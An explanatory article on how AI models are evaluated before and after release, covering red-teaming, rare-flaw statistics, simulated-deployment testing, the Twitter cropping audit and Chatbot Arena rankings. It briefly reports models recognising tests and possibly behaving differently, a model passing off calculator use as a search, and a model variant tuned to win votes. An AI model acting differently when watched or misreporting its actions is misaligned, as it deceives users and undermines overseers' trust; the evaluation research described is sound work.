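# Who evaluates deployed AI models: users, public testing and expert evaluation teams

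## What testing before release can and cannot find

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast body of text to answer whatever a person types. Companies such as OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, put these models inside products with their own instructions, settings and filters. A model is deployed when people outside the developer can use it, and deployment changes who runs into its flaws. Before deployment, expert evaluation teams do most of the testing. These teams are specialists, inside or outside the company, who test the model deliberately and with agreed access. After deployment, anyone with an account may come across flaws the specialists missed. When people not hired as specialists find or judge a model's behaviour, alone or in an organised way, they are doing public evaluation.

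Developers check a good deal before release. What slips past them depends partly on what testers think to try and partly on plain arithmetic.

### The usual checks

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the main methods. An offline evaluation is a fixed set of test prompts that the developer runs and scores without live users. It is easy to repeat, and staff can compare its scores from one version to the next, but it covers only what somebody thought to test. In hands-on expert testing, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", experienced staff spend hours with a new model and judge how its answers come across. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. In an A/B test, the company gives a small random share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Strictly speaking, an A/B test is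 already a small release, since the people in it are ordinary users doing ordinary tasks.

Red-teaming is the hardest of these methods to define. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared six exercises, run by companies such as Microsoft and Anthropic or at a public event, and found no agreement on the purpose of red-teaming or how to report it. Some teams consisted of handpicked experts, others of people recruited through paid-task websites or at a live event, and others of language models set to attack themselves. Testers with limited time kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easy to produce, so harder kinds could go completely untested. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of what had gone wrong. Feffer and colleagues say that talk of red-teaming can "verge on security theater" when it is presented as an answer to every possible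 risk, but they accept that companies may use it effectively in private.

### Fifty testers

The outside testing of GPT-4, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in March 2023, is an example of a serious test from that time. OpenAI hired 50 academics and other experts to attack the model over six months. For *OpenAI's red team*, an article in the Financial Times, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of them, most of whom earned about $100 an hour. Each expert spent between 10 and 40 hours on the work, so the whole group spent between 500 and 2,000 hours, at most roughly what one full-time employee works in a year.

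The testing was worth the time because it found dangerous answers that OpenAI was able to block before the public release. Andrew White, a chemical engineer, got the model to suggest a new nerve agent and, with added tools, to find a place that could make it. An ordinary user would hardly have known whether the suggested compound was dangerous or nonsense. But a group this size also has gaps, however skilled its members are. Roya Pakzad, who tested in English and Farsi, found that the model invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi. Boru Gollo, a Nairobi lawyer, was the only African tester, and some other languages probably had no tester at all.

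Several testers told Murgia that testing had to continue after launch. Heather Frase, who had studied how useful the model could be for crime, wanted a public ledger of incidents, similar to the ledgers that exist for consumer fraud, because "things behave differently once they're actually in use".

Use has since grown. At OpenAI's developer conference in October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and now had more than 800 million, according to Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025). By late September 2026 the company's figure was 1.2 billion, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). In December it was still "over 1.2 billion", and more than 100 million of those users were paying, according to *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026),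 an account of a Bloomberg report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

These are the company's own counts, and they do not always measure the same thing. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) pointed out that the "one billion active users" OpenAI announced in July 2026 covered all its products, including its programming assistant Codex. But the order of magnitude is not in doubt. If each of 1.2 billion people spent one minute a week with ChatGPT, they would together spend 20 million hours a week, ten thousand times the most that GPT-4's outside testers can have spent in six months. These users encounter flaws even though almost none of them are looking for any.

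### The arithmetic of rare flaws

Testing before release can miss rare flaws. Suppose a flaw appears in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and a team runs 10,000 test conversations. If conversations are independent, the chance that a flaw with probability p per conversation appears at least once in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Here that is 1 − 0.99999^10,000, or about 9.5%, so the team will probably release the model without having seen the flaw. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the team would need about 300,000 conversations, and someone would have to read each of them closely enough to notice it. If users then had 100 million conversations a day with the released model, the flaw would appear about 1,000 times a day.

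The formula holds only if test conversations resemble real ones. A red-teamer who correctly guesses where the flaw lies has a much better chance of finding it. If the flaw appears only when users do something the team never does, such as write in a certain language or talk to the model for weeks, the team has no chance of finding it, however many tests it runs.

Real evaluation sets are often smaller than the one in the example. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write that evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. A model's answers to the same query vary, so a query it refuses once may produce dangerous instructions on the five-hundredth attempt. To learn more from each query than a pass or a fail, the researchers estimate its elicitation probability, the chance p that one sampled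 answer shows the unwanted behaviour. For queries with different probabilities, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), which becomes the formula above when all the pᵢ are equal.

Most of the risk comes from the few queries most likely to produce the harmful behaviour, and the highest probabilities rise as the number of queries grows. The researchers convert each query's probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and find that the top scores rise in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it. When they used 900 queries to forecast misuse risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That margin is wide, but the forecast is more useful than a test that only reports finding no failures. The method assumes that users will ask the same sort of thing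 as the testers did, and it can only forecast behaviours that somebody has already defined.

OpenAI has since tried to make its tests resemble real use. Its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's last answer and letting the new model write its own. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why older tests mislead. They cover too few kinds of use. Test writers pick prompts that are likely to cause failures, which reveals little about how often failures will happen. And models can often tell that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. GPT-5.2, one of the models behind ChatGPT, judged 5.1% of the replayed conversations to be tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all of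 the traditional test material.

The method's forecasts are useful but still rough. When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by half or more between models, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Its largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this to the user as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the released model produced 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which engineers may be able to reduce.

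*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how staff at the digital bank Nubank test a new service agent with simulated customers, which has helped them catch faulty tool calls. But in the simulation, the tools that would change a customer's records return made-up responses, so what happens in the bank's real systems remains untested until release.

OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and warns that a run of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. The chance of seeing such a failure at least once in that run is 9.5%. At 100 million messages a day, a failure at the 1-in-200,000 limit would occur 500 times daily.

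### Four steps from flaw to repair

Even after release, a flaw that occurs 1,000 times a day can stay hidden. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in ten people who meet the flaw recognise it, and one in fifty of those report it. Then 1,000 occurrences lead to 100 recognitions and two reports. Those two reports reach the company among thousands of others about slow answers, lost passwords and refusals that users found annoying. More users would not make them stand out, because the other complaints would increase at the same rate.

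Detection, then, takes four steps, and a flaw can get lost at any of them:

1. Someone meets the flaw.
2. That person, or somebody else who sees the answer, recognises it as a flaw.
3. Someone reports it in enough detail to be of use.
4. Someone able to fix it responds.

Scale helps enormously with the first step but much less with the others. Whether users recognise a flaw depends on what they know and want. They will discover a wrong train time at the station, but they may not notice a wrong drug dose, and they may mistake flattery for good service. Developers can learn something from behaviour that users never meant as a report. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using AI models to search past conversations for signs that the user's mood had soured, and then to look for a cause in the model's answers. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain misbehaviour by the model.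 The search can work even when the user has not understood what went wrong, but it does not help find flaws that leave the user content.

Some complaints also never reach the company, because people often complain only to each other. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) gathers accounts of AI harms from social media, including complaints about calls recorded by AI and about settings that make opting out deliberately difficult. The developer will learn about a post like that only if someone there looks for it. The post may still reach other users who have seen the same problem, and they can test the system together and publicise the result. Researchers call this a user-driven audit.

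Users have the least control over the fourth step. Even when a report is perfect, the company can disagree that the behaviour is a flaw, or fix something else first.

### Learning from release, and who bears the cost

OpenAI's response to the limits of testing is iterative deployment, which means releasing models gradually, watching how people use them and applying the lessons to the next one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company held back GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019 for fear of misuse, at a time when it expected advanced AI to arrive in one sudden jump. The company now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, in which case the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. In OpenAI's view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", and gradual release also gives society time to adapt. OpenAI's *Safety and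 alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) restated the case: "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, made a commercial version of the argument in a post quoted in CIOL's *ChatGPT Passes 900 Million Weekly Users as Paid Base Grows* (2026): "As more people use ChatGPT, we learn faster too".

This claim about detection is hard to dispute. The objection is that such tests can harm users and bystanders who did not agree to them, and this dispute is older than chatbots. In 2012, researchers at Facebook and Cornell University altered the emotional tone of the posts that 689,003 Facebook users saw. When the results appeared in 2014, the researchers held that those users had consented by accepting a data policy that mentioned "research". According to *Human participants in AI research* (2023), critics replied that academic ethics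 requires consent people can understand. *Beyond the EULA* (2017) makes the more basic point that people who do not know about an experiment can neither agree to it nor leave it, and adds that the experiment's size can hide harm to individuals.

In a later case, researchers placed undisclosed AI accounts in a debating forum on Reddit and stopped after moderators, users and the site's administrators objected. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a study of the comments those accounts left, suggests that the harm from such experiments falls on a community and its norms, and that individual consent does not cover it.

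The Facebook and Reddit studies differ from a product release because the researchers concealed what they were doing, while a person who opens ChatGPT knows that a machine is answering and can close the window. The studies are more like A/B tests, in which users seldom know which version they have. The comparison fits bystanders best, because a chatbot's answer may falsely link someone to a crime even if that person never accepted any terms of service.

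A slow release solves less of this problem than it seems to. In the invented example, 1,000 people meet the flaw for every two reports, or 500 people per report. If the company releases the model to only 1% of its traffic, the flaw occurs ten times a day and a report arrives about every 50 days, still after 500 people have met it. A slow release does give the company more time to detect a flaw through its own monitoring before users report it, so OpenAI pairs limited deployment with close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. Without that monitoring, a slow release mostly spreads the same harm over more days. Letting 500 people meet a flaw for each report is tolerable if the model gets dates wrong, but appalling if it encourages self-harm.

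If faults were recognized and reported more often, fewer people would be exposed to each one before it was found, and volunteers could help with both. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" phase before a launch for people who want to give feedback. People who sign up to look for faults should notice and report more of them than people using the model for everyday tasks. They have also agreed to the test, though they cannot agree on behalf of other people it affects.

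## Twitter's image cropping: users find a bias the company had tested for

One of the best-documented user-driven audits examined a far simpler system than a chatbot, the machine-learning model that Twitter (now X) began using in 2018 to crop photographs for timeline previews. The model learned from recordings of human eye movements to give each point in a picture a saliency score, an estimate of how likely people are to look there first. The software then crops the picture around the highest-scoring point. If a picture has two faces far apart, only one fits in the preview.

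According to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021), which draws on interviews with Twitter staff, the crop had applied to all of the site's roughly 200 million daily users since January 2018. A complaint about race did not spread widely until 32 months later. Such a bias is hard for users to notice, because people scrolling past a preview do not see whom it leaves out, and people whose own photo crops badly have little reason to suspect a pattern.

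### A weekend of test pictures

On 18 September 2020 Colin Madland, a white PhD student, posted on Twitter that Zoom had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face and erased him from a video call. Madland attached a picture of them both. Twitter's preview showed only Madland, even after he swapped the two men's positions.

Other users began testing the crop over the weekend. Höppner (2020) described the best-known test in *Is Twitter's image-cropping feature racist?*, a report for the German broadcaster DW. The programmer Tony Arcieri put Barack Obama and the white senator Mitch McConnell far apart in one large image. The preview cropped out Obama wherever Arcieri placed him and whatever colour the men's ties were, until Arcieri inverted the image's colours. DW then tested the footballers Jerome Boateng and Bastian Schweinsteiger and the actors Will Smith and Tom Cruise, and the preview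 left out the white man in both pairs.

In The Irish Times' *Twitter apologises for its ‘racist’ image cropping algorithm*, a Twitter spokesperson said that staff had tested for racial and gender bias before release and found none, but accepted that the company needed to do more analysis because of users' examples. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) described the test. Staff combined two faces in one image in random order, ran the model and recorded which face had the highest score. They did this 200 times for each of four comparisons: white with Black, white with Indian, white with Asian, and male with female. The company admitted it should have published the method at the time.

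### Too few pairs

The team had therefore tested for nearly the same thing as Arcieri. Its most likely mistake was testing too few pairs of photographs. Twitter later found that the crop kept the white face in about 54 of every 100 pairs, 4 points more than an even split. A test of 200 pairs has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, so it would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a bias that small. For an 80% chance, the team would have needed about 1,200 pairs. However, Twitter's post doesn't give the number of pairs tested, and the choice of photographs may also have been part of the problem.

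The viral pictures were weaker evidence than a table of 200 trials, though they looked much more convincing. The same picture always produced the same preview, so reposting the one of Obama and McConnell added no new evidence. Arcieri's versions all used the same two faces, so they could not separate the effect of skin colour from that of other differences, such as McConnell's wide smile, a possibility Höppner raises. People also tend to share striking results and forget dull ones. If 1,000 users each tried one new Black–white pair, about 540 would see the white face kept if the true rate were 54%, but about 500 would see the same result, and have a damning picture to post, if there were no bias.

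Vinay Prabhu, one of the users who saw this difficulty, ran 92 trials with portraits from a research collection, and his results leaned towards Black faces (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021, *Image Cropping on Twitter*). With 92 trials, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so his experiment could not settle the matter either.

Users did give Twitter a reason to look again at the crop, and they showed why it mattered. Their examples came from pictures people wanted to post, where it mattered if a face was cut out. Madland, for instance, was posting about Zoom failing to show his colleague when Twitter's crop cut the colleague out of the picture too. Users also raised problems that the release test could not have detected, because it only counted whose face scored higher. Some said the crop centred on women's bodies, and others objected that the person posting had no say in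 how the picture was cropped.

### What the company's study added

Yee and her two co-authors, all at Twitter, gathered photographs of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database that also records gender and ethnic group. They had 621 pictures of Black women, 1,348 of Black men, 213 of white women and 606 of white men. For each pair of groups, they picked one picture at random from each group, joined the two side by side and recorded which picture contained the highest score. They repeated this 10,000 times per pair, which gave a margin of error of one percentage point.

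An unbiased cropping algorithm would pick each group half the time. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reported the first four differences below, and the last comes from the full study.

| Comparison | Group the crop kept more often | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
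| White and Black men | White men | 52% |
| White women and Black men | White women | 63.5% |

The users were right about the direction of the racial bias, but it was much smaller than the viral pictures suggested. When a picture paired a Black man with a white man, as Arcieri's had, the crop would show the Black man 48 times in 100. Gender made a bigger difference than race, although most of the outcry had been about race.

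With random pairing, the result no longer depended on one man's smile. The researchers could also change one condition at a time. When they scored each photograph separately and then compared the scores, the gender gap remained, but the white advantage faded among women and turned into a Black advantage among men. So the racial gap depended partly on the rest of the picture. The researchers suspect that the cause was contrast, because most of the photographs had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out, while Prabhu had used white ones. They call this explanation speculative.

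The one-point margin also accounts only for chance in which photographs were drawn. Each white woman's photograph appeared about 47 times in every pairing, and celebrity portraits differ from the pictures most people post, so the gap in ordinary use could have been larger or smaller.

The study did not support users' complaints about how the software cropped women's bodies. Among 100 photographs of each gender, at most three crops centred on something other than the head, typically a jersey number or a badge. The sample was small, and Yee and colleagues argue that a preview of a headless woman can demean her whatever the reason for the crop. They also warn against dismissing small differences in the scores. Because the software always chooses the single highest-scoring point, a face that scores only slightly higher than another gets the entire preview every time anyone posts that picture.

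### Withdrawal, a bounty and the end of the team

Public pressure led Twitter to promise a change before it had these numbers. In a post on 1 October 2020, 13 days after Madland's, Twitter said that its analyses had still not shown racial or gender bias, but it committed to rely less on automatic cropping. In March 2021 it began testing full-size previews of standard photographs on phones, and by May, when it published the study, all mobile users had them. The change reached the website later. Yee and colleagues supported the withdrawal of automatic cropping regardless of the measured bias, because even a perfectly even-handed crop takes a choice away from the person posting.

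The study had treated race as Black or white and gender as male or female. The team behind it, called META (Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability, unrelated to the company Meta), asked outsiders to look for what the study had missed. The team's director, Rumman Chowdhury, borrowed the idea of the bug bounty, in which companies pay people who report security holes. Twitter (2021) shared the model and the cropping code and accepted entries from 30 July to 6 August 2021, in time for the hacker conference DEF CON. The five prizes totaled $7,000, according to Tech Brew (2021). The contest had eight entries hours before the deadline and four times as many by the next morning.

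Entrants in the bounty challenge extended the list of known biases well beyond race and gender, according to Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*. Bogdan Kulynych, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, won by showing that the model gave higher scores to slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned faces. Others found that it rarely picked out people with white hair and that it favored English text over Arabic script in memes. Unlike the users in September 2020, the entrants had the model itself and could run as many controlled comparisons as they liked.

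Judging the entries was harder than in a security contest, where a break-in either works or fails. Twitter's scoring gave extra points for harms that affected more people. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected that this steered entrants away from harms to small groups, such as trans people, who may suffer the worst harm. A more basic objection was that the contest depended on Twitter's goodwill. Kayser-Bril wrote in *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* that the contest mostly revealed how powerless regulators were.

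Two years after the outcry, Twitter lost the team that had responded to it. In November 2022, after Elon Musk had bought the company, Gizmodo found posts from around half a dozen META members who said they had been laid off, and NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reported that Musk had disbanded the team. Syme's *Twitter's team focused on ethics rushed to publish research papers* relays a Wired report that members hurried to release studies in the weeks before the takeover. Bias bounties continued elsewhere, and Humane Intelligence ran a series of ten, which also drew on a later red-teaming event at DEF CON.

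### Research on user-driven audits

The cropping case helped to start research on how users test a system together. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, define the practice as users detecting, understanding and interrogating problematic machine behaviour through their day-to-day use of a system. They compared four cases: complaints about race in Twitter's crop, complaints about gender in the same crop, a campaign by small businesses that suspected the review site Yelp of punishing firms that did not advertise, and a dispute over hotel ratings on Booking.com. An audit typically starts with one person's observation, which others publicise and then test, and at best it ends in a remedy. The users decide what to try next, unlike hired crowds of testers, whose tasks are set by researchers.

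Shen and colleagues argue that users can find what experts miss because they know the setting. One product team spent months removing gender and racial bias from software that captions images, and learned only after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". The argument fits Twitter less well. Twitter's team had anticipated pictures with two faces of different races, although Shen and colleagues say its test failed because people used the crop in ways the team had not anticipated. They also describe the people who start these audits as "everyday users", but researchers or programmers began several of the cases on their wider list. One was Latanya Sweeney, who found her own name linked to an arrest record in Google's advertising.

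In *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023), Li, Kingsley and colleagues study how participants divide the work. They collected 17,984 tweets from four cases, coded 1,800 by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. Besides Twitter's crop, the cases were the Apple Card, which often gave husbands much higher credit limits than their wives; the app Portrait AI, which often redrew people of other races as white; and ImageNet Roulette, a website that showed people the often offensive labels an image classifier gave their photos. Ordinary users started the Twitter, Apple Card and Portrait AI cases, while the makers of ImageNet Roulette had built it to expose bias.

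Li and colleagues sort the tweets into five roles: proposing an explanation, supplying evidence for or against one, passing on information, placing the matter in a wider context, and mainly expressing anger. One person can post several kinds. The researchers conclude that passing on information and expressing anger seem especially important for getting a company or an authority to respond, even though such tweets add no evidence. At least three of the four cases led to some change. But the researchers chose cases that had already attracted many people, and they did not compare them with audits that went unnoticed, so they cannot show that the anger caused the changes. Twitter's promise of 1 October is consistent with their conclusion.

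Companies have reasons to want users' help before a fault becomes a scandal. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, interviewed 12 practitioners from nine technology companies and worked with them on designs for user audits. All 12 had already tried involving users, so the sample leaves out companies that never wanted to. The practitioners hoped to learn how a fault feels to the person it affects, find what their own teams had overlooked, and collect evidence to help them argue for fairness work inside the company.

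They struggled to recruit people with the relevant background, and to guide them without passing on the team's own blind spots. They also had trouble combining the answers. If a caption insults a group that makes up 5% of the testers, it will probably still pass a majority vote. Higher up in the company, worries about publicity, privacy and legal risk were also obstacles, as was the weak commercial case for protecting small groups.

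### From public pictures to private chats

None of these studies examined private conversations with a chatbot, and their findings only partly apply to them. Local knowledge should still help users spot errors. A person who keeps a religious custom will notice a wrong answer about it sooner than a tester who has never heard of it, just as worshippers would notice a mosque captioned as a church. The practitioners' problems with recruitment and majority votes should also be much the same for chatbots.

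Users have a much harder time checking one another's findings about chatbots. Anyone could upload Arcieri's picture to Twitter and see the result immediately, and anyone can paste a suspect sentence into a translation program or repeat a search, though search results may differ by country. But a chatbot's answer can depend on everything said earlier in the conversation, and the same question may get a different answer the next time. If a prompt produces a harmful answer one time in twenty and five strangers each try it once, there is a 77% chance that none of them will see anything wrong, and they may conclude that the first person made it up.

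Chatbot complaints are more like the Apple Card complaints than the cropping complaints, because strangers couldn't rerun the credit decisions. Couples could at least report and compare their two credit limits, though. A chatbot user who wants others to check a complaint may have to publish the whole conversation, and few people will do that if it was about their health or marriage.

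## Chatbot Arena: ranking models by public vote

Chatbot Arena is a website that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. This takes much less effort than making a public complaint, because they don't have to convince anyone else. The organisers combine millions of these choices into a ranking of models. The site later became LMArena and then, in late January 2026, Arena.

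### From votes to scores

A visitor types a prompt, and the site sends it to two models it selects. Their answers appear side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can keep talking to both models before voting for either answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote so that, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, nobody can judge a model by its reputation. A choice between two answers to the same prompt is called a pairwise vote.

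Counting wins alone would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. The Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also has a long history in sports rankings. It gives each model a single score, R, and predicts the outcome of any pairing from the difference between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose A has 1,300 points and B has 1,200. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, so P is 1/1.56, and A should win about 64% of the votes that have a winner. The software picks the scores that make the actual votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each model.

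The leading models' scores are much closer together than those in this example. In March 2026, the top model won only 58% of votes against the model in 20th place (Hays, Li and colleagues, *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, 2026). By the formula, that is a gap of about 56 points, or roughly three points per place.

The scores are also purely relative. Adding 500 points to every model's score would not change any prediction. If every model gave dangerous advice on some subject and visitors pressed "both are bad" each time, the votes might pull the models' scores closer together, but they could not lower all of them. The button is the Arena's closest equivalent to a flaw report, but it does not record what was wrong.

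The ranking is reliable only if several assumptions hold. One number must be enough to describe a model, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will usually beat C. The votes must be a fair sample of each model's performance, and the kinds of questions people ask must stay roughly the same over time. A chain of comparisons must connect every model to every other. The method also treats votes as independent, but one person may cast many, and *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the published data does not identify voters.

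Some of these assumptions are wrong but do little harm. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) checked the first against 1.8 million votes. Votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predicted, probably because voters judge near-copies on the few details that differ. Correcting for this hardly changed the ranking. The correction matters more to a developer who wants to know how clearly people prefer a new version to the old one, since the uncorrected scores understate the difference.

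### What voters choose

Arena users ask whatever they like, which makes the test harder to prepare for than a fixed exam, but their questions are not representative of ordinary use. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. About 30% of the prompts concerned software or AI. More than 1,000 were simple greetings, and voters picked a winner for 79% of these, although the answers often barely differed. In another 205, users asked how many r's are in "strawberry", a well-known trick question.

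The mix of topics affects which models rank highest. None of the eight Claude models, made by Anthropic, reached the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. Minimax-m1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics. The overall ranking could therefore badly mislead someone who wants help with spreadsheets, even if every vote was sensible.

Many math problems have one right answer, so they can also be used to check the voters. Jung and colleagues had two language models mark the answers and kept the 2,143 cases where the two agreed. In 23% of these, about 490, one answer was right and the other wrong, and the right one won 74% of the time. Voters clearly did better than chance, but they missed errors in things like discounts, taxes and square roots. In another 67% of cases, both answers were right, yet voters still picked a winner more than half the time.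 The researchers suspect that the style of the explanation often decided these votes.

Surge AI gives a much worse figure. In a post attacking the Arena, it says it analysed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge sells expert judgments of models' answers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that unpaid volunteers judge badly. Surge also does not explain in the post how it chose the votes, who reviewed them or whether a tie counted as a disagreement.

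One of its examples is easy to check, though. A voter preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan (about 64 square inches) is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one (117 square inches). Such examples prove that voters sometimes prefer a confident wrong answer, but not that they do so half the time.

Voters also tend to prefer longer answers with more formatting. The Arena responded with style control, which estimates how much these features help a model win and removes that advantage from its score. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), a study that uses the same method, style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025. The correction works for features that software can count, but it does not detect mistakes such as a cake pan that is too small. It also does not correct for voters' preference for answers that agree with them or for the rise in their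 standards over time.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

A more serious criticism was that the organisers' own rules gave a few large companies advantages that distorted the ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reached this conclusion after studying 2 million battles, as the Arena calls its comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

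Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere or its research arm, and the Arena ranks Cohere's models. The authors disclose this in the paper and explain that they began the study because one of their own models seemed to be appearing in too few battles. Their interest in the outcome is a reason to check their interpretation carefully, but they could hardly have noticed some of these practices without submitting models themselves.

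Their main complaint was that a company could privately test several unreleased variants of a model under code names, see how each one scored, and have only its preferred version listed. Between January and March 2025, the researchers found 27 such variants from Meta, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on the Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images. Google had ten on the main site, and academic laboratories had none.

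Surge AI accuses Meta of tuning a version of one of these models, Llama 4 Maverick, to win on the Arena. When asked what time it was, this version replied with bullet points, bold text and emojis, and never gave a simple answer. Surge does not document what Meta intended, but the large number of private variants shows that Meta put a lot of effort into the Arena. Singh and colleagues add that nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use.

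The second complaint was that some companies received far more data than others. The researchers estimated that Google's models received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Companies with many private variants collected more prompts. The Arena also showed some companies' models far more often. On its busiest day, a single Google or OpenAI model could take part in 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for a model from the small company Reka. A company that ran its own model received every prompt sent to it, while a developer whose model ran on someone else's computers had to ask the Arena for a 20% share.

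To test how much Arena data helps a model, the researchers trained three versions of a small language model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples coming from the Arena. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using another language model as the judge. The three versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons. On MMLU, a general multiple-choice test, the version without Arena data scored 66.5%, and the other two scored slightly lower, at 64.4% and 65.9%. Training on Arena data made the model better at the Arena's kind of question, with no sign of a broader improvement.

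Repeated prompts may partly explain this. Of the prompts the researchers saw in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A company that had collected many prompts from one month would therefore already have some of the next month's.

The researchers also found that 205 of the 243 models had practically stopped appearing in battles, although the Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. Among open models, 88–89% had been removed, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. Removing models matters because the questions change over time. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, Singh and colleagues retired one model halfway through, just as the second task was becoming more common. The final ranking of all four models differed from the one produced when every model stayed in, because the retired model's old results no longer reflected how it would have done on the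 new questions.

### Why the best of ten scores too high

Choosing the best of several private results inflates a score even if nobody cheats. Suppose a company enters ten equally good variants, all with a true score of 1,200, and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. That is roughly the uncertainty after 1,200 decisive votes against evenly matched opponents. Each variant is as likely to score too low as too high, but there is only a 1 in 1,024 chance that all ten will score too low, and an 82% chance that at least one will score more than 10 points too high.

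On average, the highest of ten such results is 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, so the company can expect to publish a score of about 1,215 for a model whose true score is 1,200. With two variants, the published score would be about 6 points too high on average, and with 27, about 20 points. A rival that enters only one model will often rank below the company's model even if the rival's true score is 10 points higher.

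In practice, variants differ in quality, so some of the gain is real. If their true scores also vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best measured result of ten will be about 22 points above the average, half from genuine quality and half from luck. The part due to luck shrinks as new votes arrive. It halves if the chosen variant receives as many votes after release as before and the site averages them all, and it disappears if the site counts only the new votes.

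Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site with two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger Aya model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

### The organisers' reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's organisers welcomed some of the paper's recommendations but disputed most of its main findings.

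| Finding or criticism | LMArena's reply |
|---|---|
| A few companies had privileged access to private testing | Any provider may test as many variants as capacity allows, and large companies simply build more models. Cohere had tested nine since January 2025, including image models |
| The policy was undisclosed | The rules on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024 |
| Choosing the best variant can add 100 points | That number came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread. The real effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it fades with new votes |
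| Identical models received different scores | Their margins of error overlapped, so this was ordinary noise |
| Open models received a small share of the data | Open models account for 40.9% once open-weight models are included |
| Arena data improves performance by 112% | The experiment used 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, with no human votes |
| Large companies' models appear more often | The Arena shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience |

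The organisers are right about the 100 points. The paper is inconsistent, reporting a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. After 3,000 decisive votes, the chance error should be about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high, which is close to the organisers' 11. But the list is so crowded that, with the gaps between models in March 2026, 11 points would move a model up three or four places near the top.

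The 17-point difference between the identical copies is well within the noise, as the organisers say, but a company could still publish the better score and rank several places higher. The dispute over open models is mostly about definitions. The paper counts open-weight and fully open-source models separately, and its two figures add up to 38.6%, close to the organisers' number.

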